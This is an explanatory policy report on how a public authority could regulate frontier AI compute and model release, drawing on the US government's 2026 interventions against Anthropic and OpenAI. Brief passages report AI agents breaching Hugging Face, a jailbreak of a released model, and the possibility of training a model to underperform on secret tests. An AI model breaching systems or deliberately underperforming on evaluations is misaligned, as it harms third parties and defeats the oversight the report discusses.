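# Designing a Public Authority for Frontier AI Compute and Model Release

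## What such an authority would oversee, and the basic choices

A public authority for frontier AI is a government body that sets or enforces rules for the most capable current AI models. Lawmakers often call these frontier models, and most laws identify them by the amount of computation used to train them, sometimes with an additional test of spending or revenue. A small number of companies build them, most of them in the United States and China. For most of the technology's history, those companies alone have decided how large a model to train, which tests to run on it and when to let outsiders use it.

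That arrangement came under strain in 2026. During the summer, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Admissions of similar failures followed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the United Kingdom's protections, including the lack of any legal power to examine a model or halt its deployment. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) had already proposed a dedicated, flexible regulator for the United Kingdom, built on broad principles.

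A drafter has to decide what the authority oversees, when in a model's life cycle it may intervene, and how far elected politicians can direct it.

### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It differs from FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

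Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most such models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) attributes about two of these to the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to correct each parameter, takes about twice as many, or four.

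Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in *UberWeb* (2026). That is roughly a sixth of 10²⁵, the level above which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and less than a fiftieth of 10²⁶, the threshold that American drafters have mostly used. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. The calculation counts only these active parameters, so a model can be very large on disk and still have modest training compute.

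A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they actually reached, known as utilisation. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. Utilisation is the least reliable input. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the model family of that name, applies the hardware method with utilisation measured during training and reports a total about 2.2 times what a blanket 30% utilisation would have given. An honest developer could therefore miss the Commission's margin by misjudging utilisation alone, which matters a good deal for a model close to a legal threshold.

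The authority would also have to decide which operations to count. The Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic data, including samples it throws away, but not safety testing or failed experiments. When a developer distils a larger "parent" model by training a new model to imitate it, the Commission also leaves out the compute that went into the parent. A distilled model can therefore have much of its parent's ability while its compute count is only a small fraction of the parent's.

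### Why governments look at compute at all

Regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct than regulating by compute, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points out that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and that a third party such as the company renting out the chips may be able to check the figure without seeing the model. Using a lot of compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold keeps small firms and universities out of scope. Capability has tended to rise with compute, although Erben and colleagues consider the link weaker than it was.

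The physical infrastructure behind frontier AI also appeals to regulators. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that frontier training depends on huge, visible data centres and on chips from a very concentrated supply chain, so oversight could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in that chain have one to three suppliers, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

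Belfield added that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. That has now happened to a considerable degree. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese technology news report. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Its author worries that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. A reply to the post noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

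On the Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second at peak, half of that in practice), a run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies about 26,000 chips for three months, while a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2,600 for the same period. The smaller run is still a serious industrial undertaking, but many more organisations could manage it, and it is easier to miss. Anthropic has nonetheless recommended 10²⁵ FLOP as a regulatory threshold since June 2026, as IT之家 also reported. The company expects the lower threshold to bring more of its own models into scope.

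*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the underlying problem that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute is probably best understood as an early alarm that can help an authority identify which training runs deserve a closer look, but it gives little indication of what the authority will find.

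### Release and internal deployment

Release means making a model available outside the company that developed it. The two common ways to do this leave an authority in very different positions.

A developer can keep a model on its own servers and have customers send requests to it, which lets the developer limit what the service does, correct it, or switch it off. Alternatively, the developer can publish the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, and anyone can then download them, run the model privately, alter it and pass it on. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that witnesses told the committee some models cannot reliably be recalled once they have spread. An authority can allow a hosted service to launch, monitor it, and order a suspension if something goes wrong, but its last useful decision about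 published weights comes before publication.

A national authority can stop a domestic company from publishing a model, but it cannot stop weights published abroad from entering the country, however well its release rule is written. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, and that Chinese developers are publishing more and more weights.

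Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model before release, or without ever releasing it. It has become more than a technicality because developers now use their models to write software and to help build the next model. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Charts that Anthropic published in December show three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that the public has never used. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

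An authority whose powers begin at release would have had no say over any of the three. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for risk assessments that cover internal use, and the company has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. The objection to regulating this stage is mostly practical. Unlike a release, internal use often has no clear date or audience, since researchers try out many versions of a model during training. An authority would need to put inspectors on site or rely heavily on the developer's own reports.

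### What a statute does when it creates a public body

A government can open an office by executive decision, and close or redirect it the same way. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary turned the country's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission without a vote in Congress. A body created by statute is harder to undo, because only the legislature can repeal the statute.

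The statute also sets out the body's functions, meaning the jobs it exists to do, and its powers, meaning what it can compel others to do. It specifies who appoints the leaders, how long they serve, and who can dismiss them. It provides funding, either from general taxation or from fees. It also requires the body to publish reports, submit to audits, appear before legislators, and defend its decisions in court.

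An authority's functions are easy to confuse with its powers. The UK's AI Security Institute has had the function of testing advanced models since 2023, but it cannot require developers to submit them. When Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, as Mondaq reported in a review of British AI policy, the institute could not insist. The government promised the institute a further £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but more money would not have enabled it to compel Anthropic to submit the model.

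CAISI is in a similar position, and no statute establishes either body. In June a US House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Legislation to establish the centre within the Commerce Department, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, had still not passed in late November, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Its sponsors hoped to pass it before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027.

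No statute can settle every detail, so legislatures usually delegate some rule-making to the agency itself. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that an agency can write more detailed rules than a legislature, revise them faster, and generally draw on more expertise, while a statute has more democratic legitimacy and stands up better in court. Many regimes combine the two, with a broad definition in the act and a technical one that the agency keeps current. This arrangement is attractive for frontier AI, where a compute figure written into law can be out of date within a couple of years, provided that the legislature has been clear about how much power it is delegating.

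### Independence and democratic control

Formal independence is the set of written rules that protect a body from political instruction, such as fixed terms for its leaders, limits on dismissal, and a budget that a minister cannot cut at will. Actual independence is how far the body makes its own decisions in practice, free of pressure from politicians or the industry it oversees. Democratic control is voters' ability, through the people they elect, to decide what the body is for and to change course when they dislike the results.

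Strong legal protections did not shield the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from political pressure. In 1971 its governors held fourteen-year terms, and a president could remove them only for cause. Yet White House recordings show President Richard Nixon pressing the chairman, Arthur Burns, for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. Economists still dispute how much the pressure changed policy.

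A later chairman, Paul Volcker, did resist pressure, holding to a policy that took short-term interest rates to nearly 20% in 1981. Unemployment passed 10% the following year, farmers drove their tractors to the bank's headquarters in protest, and a member of Congress moved to impeach him. Inflation fell from above 13% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983, and many people now regard the policy as right. But voters had not chosen Volcker, and people who lost their jobs could not directly overrule him. If the policy had been a mistake, the same protections would have kept it in place.

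An AI authority would face both problems. If it depended on developers for access to the models it tests, it would also have a reason not to offend them, regardless of its legal relationship with ministers. Legal power to demand a model would therefore help protect its judgement. The Commons committee would address the democratic problem by dividing the work. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the result. It is less clear whether that division would hold when the evidence is uncertain and a popular product is waiting for approval.

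### Who does what in December 2026

Members of the US Congress were still reworking the main frontier AI bills at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to push for major safeguards before the G20 summit of November 2027, The Week reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

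California has gone further than either national government. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the governor recently signed a framework for independent verification organizations (private examiners that check AI systems for safety) and has published recommendations that would let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model. The state's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents.

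| Body or state | Role |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models when developers agree; has no statutory powers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models and develops standards within the Commerce Department; has no authorising statute |
| European Commission's AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026 |
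| California | Requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents; the attorney general enforces |
| New York | Has a 2025 act on safety plans and incident reports, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Has its own state law on frontier AI |

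## How the United States controlled model releases in 2026 without a statute

Congress has given no federal agency the job of approving model releases. Even so, in June 2026 the US government used an export control letter to force Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks. It also persuaded OpenAI, with only a request, to keep a new model family from the general public for about two weeks. The episode is useful to anyone drafting a statute because officials had to improvise answers to questions that a statute would normally settle in advance.

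### Testing agreements and the June order

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. On 5 May the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models, but not the power to block their release.

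The White House then argued for weeks over how far to go. An early draft of an executive order would have made review mandatory, and a draft that President Donald Trump abandoned in May allowed 90 days for review, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported. On 2 June, Trump signed a milder order, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

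The first was a classified set of tests for measuring how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Most frontier AI laws use compute thresholds instead of capability.

The second task was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Press accounts usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

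Under a further clause, nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one anyway without a new act of Congress or an existing statute, and the order invoked none. But the clause limits only its own section, and the order elsewhere preserves the authority that existing law gives each department. That includes the Commerce Department's statutory power over exports.

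### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards for public use. Three days later, at 5:21 pm, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everybody.

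The document was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies the two provisions that the department relied on:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
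- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

Applying either to a hosted AI model was new. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person regardless of country, but it accepted that the finding of risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees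 in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government's letter was unpublished, so outsiders had little to check the company's account against.

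In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a House committee a fuller official explanation. Members asked about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. Kessler would not confirm it and said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members pressed him on whether the bureau had done the evaluation itself, he pointed to CAISI.

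The department relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable became available again the next day. DW reported that a letter seen by Reuters tied the decision to commitments from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. That commitment is too general for another developer to know what it would have to do to avoid similar controls or get them lifted.

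National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* observes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The episode did get attention abroad, and at that month's G7 summit President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that a country able to cut off access overnight would harm both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies.

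### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to restrict the model at first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Axios' source, officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI received no order under any statute.

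The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were taking part, but Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance first. These accounts differ on whether OpenAI or the government had the final say over who got access, and no published rule settles which arrangement applied. OpenAI also wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

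CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a full launch. A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July.

Both accounts can be true, since no law required permission and OpenAI waited anyway. It is harder to judge how free OpenAI was to do otherwise. The company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models became unavailable, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain why it waited. But Kessler later told Congress, in what a developer could reasonably take as a threat, that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow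 the process in the June order.

### The framework that nobody published

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline in early August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the final version with invited companies, and the White House indicated that it did not plan to publish the framework. The June order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

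Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people whom officials briefed. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models, whose weights are not public, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Neither of those last two terms is clearly defined. The framework limits which employees can use a model during the 30-day review, and it calls for a high-security environment and detailed access logs. These rules fit the June order, which made the government's access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

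Leaving out open models is strange on safety grounds, since nobody can recall them once they are released. The exclusion may reflect the limits of a scheme that depends on goodwill. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), a source said that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that.

In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which needs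 developers' consent to access their models.

On 4 October President Trump announced another body, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. A president can set up a task force without Congress, but doing so gives its members no powers over companies beyond those their agencies already have by law. The director of national intelligence coordinates the intelligence services and is not a regulator.

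### The arguments for and against

Speed is the best argument for what the administration did. Export law let it act the same evening, while an ordinary regulation takes months and a statute often takes years. Fortune (2026) reported that Benno Kass, the Commerce Department's spokesman, defended the partial release of Mythos 5 by citing how much the department had done "in just two weeks". Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a hostile essay by Conner for the Center for American Progress, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it.

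There is also a case for secrecy. Detailed tests of what a model can break into would interest foreign intelligence services, and a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them. A voluntary scheme also spares companies the cost of a licensing system. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, welcomed the June order's "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

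Critics on the left and right doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it de facto involuntary preapproval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it looked more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from the Biden administration. Semafor also reported that companies worried firms outside the briefings would skip the review because they knew too little about it. If so, a scheme meant to impose little burden would work best for the largest developers, three of which had seen it in draft.

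Conner's main worry is favouritism. He argues that without public rules, a president could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's release while a rival's goes ahead. These cases are hypothetical, and he does not show that politics decided either of the June interventions. But the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and was already in a legal fight with the company, and because the process is secret, the government has no good way to prove that the two matters were separate.

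The administration has used the secrecy argument to justify more than it supports. Secrecy is a reason to withhold the tests, but hardly a reason to withhold the procedure. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A frontier AI rule could also publish its thresholds and keep the assessment methods classified. The argument from speed is sounder, but it supports an emergency power, which can still have a time limit and a duty to explain its use afterwards.

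### What the episode leaves for a statute to settle

1. **Who decides?** The NSA's director sets the threshold, CAISI tests, two White House offices made the request to OpenAI and the commerce secretary signed the letters to Anthropic. Licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, but Kessler testified that an is-informed letter does not need their sign-off. The August framework gives the review to various officials and not to any single office.
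2. **By what test?** Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model, because every developer's safeguards have some such weakness. The government has not published the standard it applied.
3. **Within what time?** The order caps early access at 30 days, without providing for what happens if officials are not satisfied by then. The controls on Anthropic's models ended when the commerce secretary chose to withdraw them.
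4. **With what reasons?** A developer needs enough detail to fix the fault or dispute it, and other developers need to know what to avoid. Some of that detail may have to stay classified.
5. **Subject to whose review?** The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. An export control letter is at least a formal act that a court might examine, but a company that agrees to an informal request has no order to appeal against.

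## Deciding which decisions elected politicians keep

In the US episode of June 2026, a few officials decided how much risk was too much, whether a model exceeded that limit, and what to do next, sometimes all in one letter. A statute can separate these decisions. The table compares four such decisions with their equivalents for nuclear power stations, which regulators have overseen for decades.

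| Decision | Nuclear power station | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | How likely may a neighbour be to die because of the plant? | How much extra danger is tolerable in return for the model's benefits? |
| Technical standard | Which designs and checks keep a plant within that limit? | Which tests, pass marks and safeguards keep a model within it? |
| Compliance finding | Does this reactor meet the standard? | Does this model meet the standard? |
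| Emergency decision | Who orders a shutdown, and who allows a restart? | Who suspends a model, and for how long? |

Unless a government steps in, developers make all four decisions themselves. According to the Society for Computers and Law, they told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but each applies its own threshold and judges whether its own systems meet it. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, objects that Anthropic's executives chose which businesses got early access to Mythos, while the British government had no formal say. Anthropic also chose the length of a delay that may well be wise. On 30 November Dario Amodei said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

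A regulator can also end up setting the risk limit because nobody else has. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the inquiry's inspector recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The resulting paper, *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), suggested that no member of the public should bear a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 from any large industrial plant. Britain divides the work more deliberately in monetary policy, where the Chancellor of the Exchequer sets the inflation target and a Bank of England committee chooses the interest rate it expects will meet it.

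### Why politicians might tie their own hands

The classic argument for delegation is that it can make a government's promises believable. In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone started from what economists call time inconsistency, in which a policy that suits a government when it is announced may no longer suit it when the time comes to act. Firms and voters foresee this and discount the announcement. Democracy makes this worse, because no parliament can bind the next one and ministers have an election to think about. A government can address the problem by giving the decision to people who do not face that election and who care more about the long-run goal than ministers do.

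A minister who promises to block any model that fails a safety test may find the promise hard to keep. By the time one fails, hospitals may be waiting for it and investors will have paid for the data centres. Blocking the model would cause visible losses to prevent an accident that nobody would ever see. A developer that expects the minister to give way has less reason to spend money on safety.

In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), Majone later distinguished two reasons to delegate. A minister who wants expertise or to save time should pick an agent who shares the minister's aims, but one who wants credibility should pick an agent who doesn't, because an agent with the same aims would give way whenever the minister would. Majone also argued that independent bodies should handle only policies that aim to make society as a whole better off, and that elected majorities should make decisions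 that mainly take from one group to give to another.

Recent British history partly supports him. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In January 2025 the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation, said it would consult shortly and promised the AI Security Institute a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The institute still has no statutory footing. By September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), was telling the chair of the Commons business committee only that the government was considering the full range of possible interventions.

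A government that struggles to keep a promise to legislate might also struggle to keep a promise to block a popular model. But the problem may be indecision rather than weak commitment. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address. Delegation helps a government stick to a decision it has already made, so it is not much use to one that is still undecided.

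### Bureaucrats or politicians

The economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini approached the question through incentives. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), they asked who would perform a public task better if both types of official cared mainly about their own careers. The outcome of the task depends on effort and ability:

y = a + θ

Here y is the outcome, a is effort and θ is ability. Officials would rather exert less effort, and they choose how much to exert before they know how able they will be at the task. Onlookers cannot tell effort from ability. Bureaucrats want their peers and future employers to think they are able. Politicians want to be re-elected, which requires them to do at least as well as voters would expect a replacement to do.

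The mechanism is easiest to see if onlookers measure the outcome without error. Officials then add effort until its marginal cost, C′(a), equals what a little more of it earns them:

Bureaucrat: C′(a) = b

Politician: C′(a) = r / (σ√(2π))

In these formulas, b is the value of one more unit of perceived ability, r is the value of holding office, and σ is the standard deviation of ability, or how widely it varies. The politician's formula multiplies the value of office by the chance that slightly more effort changes who wins the election. When ability varies widely, differences in ability decide most elections, and extra effort rarely changes the result. Doubling σ therefore halves the politician's incentive but does not affect the bureaucrat's.

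Alesina and Tabellini concluded that bureaucrats do better at technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, and at tasks where it is very uncertain whether the official has the right abilities. For tasks that redistribute income, the answer is ambiguous and depends on how one can instruct the bureaucrat. In their 2004 working paper of the same name, they add that politicians do better when the public's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or when compensating the losers is important. Bureaucrats do better when short-termism is a danger or vested interests have a lot at stake.

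Measuring an AI model's ability to break into computer networks looks like a job for bureaucrats, since it is difficult and few people can do it well. Deciding whether a country should accept more cyberattacks in return for faster medical research looks like a job for politicians. This model for dividing tasks fits AI safety less well in one respect, because it assumes that onlookers can see the outcome. If an authority prevents a disaster, there is nothing to see, so its peers can judge it only by its reasoning, and only if it publishes enough of that reasoning.

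### Tucker's tests applied to model release

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, turned this kind of argument into a checklist in *Unelected Power* (2018). On his account, legislators should insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only if:

- they can specify its goal;
- society's preferences are reasonably settled;
- politicians have trouble committing to the policy themselves;
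- the agency's tools are likely to work;
- the agency will not have to make big choices about distribution, social values or political power.

**The goal.** Anyone can check a central bank's performance by comparing published inflation with its target, but a goal such as "prevent AI catastrophes" is much harder to check. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, which most people would find appalling, there would be about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one. Parliament therefore couldn't tell whether a decade without a catastrophe was due to the authority's work or to luck. A narrower goal would be better, such as ensuring that no released model gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, because examiners can at least test for that.

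The British public seems to have decided that AI should be regulated. Ritchie cites one poll in which 89% wanted an independent AI regulator and another, from 2026, in which 85% thought the country needed stronger laws. But these figures do not show how much risk respondents would accept in exchange for better public services.

Parliament's committees have disagreed about which AI harms should take priority. According to the Society for Computers and Law, a House of Lords committee thought in 2024 that the government was too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrated on discrimination, privacy and redress. Two months later, the Commons business committee focused mostly on dangerous frontier models. In the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement over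 what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

Model release passes the commitment test most easily, for Majone's reasons. President Trump offered an extreme version of the alternative in September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as WSOC-TV also reported. A safeguard that depends on the president can change when a new one takes office or the current one changes his mind.

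**Tools.** Central banks have long experience of what happens when they raise interest rates, but nobody has comparable experience with release rules. A model can pass a test and still have a dangerous ability that the examiners failed to draw out. A national authority also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights. Tucker also wants a community of outside experts who can check the agency's work, but in frontier AI many of those experts work for the companies the authority would regulate.

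**Distribution, values and power.** The release decision as a whole is a poor candidate for delegation on this criterion. Choosing which banks or foreign governments get a model first gives them an advantage over the rest. A ban on publishing weights shifts power from people who would run their own models to companies that sell access. Finding that a model scored above or below a published pass mark involves much less judgment about who should gain or lose.

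There is therefore a good case for letting an insulated authority make compliance findings and write much of the technical standard, but a weak one for letting it set the risk limit. For emergencies, Tucker wants the rules to specify in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limits of its powers. A frontier AI statute could do this by letting the authority suspend a model briefly and requiring ministers and then Parliament to approve any longer suspension.

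### What can go wrong with delegation

Critics of delegation doubt that anyone can keep technical questions and value choices separate for long. Someone has to choose which dangers to test for, and an authority that tests for biological weapons but not for racial bias has ranked those harms, even if it publishes only scores. Setting a pass mark also requires a value choice. A model that must refuse 99% of dangerous requests can still comply with one in a hundred, and a determined attacker can make thousands of requests.

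Delegation also makes it harder for voters to overturn a policy they dislike, as Americans found when Paul Volcker raised interest rates. Ministers might welcome that. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (2005), Alesina and Tabellini found that self-interested politicians like to delegate risky policies to shift the blame, and that the tasks they delegate are generally not the ones society would benefit from delegating. Few ministers would want to put their name to a tolerable number of deaths from AI, but a statute can require the minister to sign and publish the risk limit.

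Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is another worry. The Lords committee called the risk "real and growing" in 2024. Frontier developers control the models, employ many of the experts and offer many of the jobs an examiner might want next. Even MPs depend on them for information. At the opening session of the Commons inquiry in October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave evidence first, followed by representatives of four developers. The AI Security Institute and government officials came last, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

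Keeping decisions with ministers would not solve the problem, since companies lobby ministers too, and Alesina and Tabellini counted powerful vested interests as a reason to delegate. Having ministers set the limit and the authority make the findings would not solve it either, because a lax limit or a lax finding is enough to let a dangerous model through. But if ministers publish the limit and the authority publishes its findings, outsiders have a better chance of seeing which of them gave way to lobbying.

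### Whether a central regulator is the wrong instrument

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that frontier AI needs governance but thinks a central government regulator is a poor way to provide it, for practical and political reasons. He doubts that traditional regulation can adapt fast enough. By his figures, algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year while computing gets cheaper, so an expensive AI capability costs about a tenth as much within 12 months. Developers also change their models almost weekly.

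Ball proposes that government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers, so that different approaches could be tried against one another. Joining the scheme would be voluntary. A developer that joined and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over its customers' misuse of its models.

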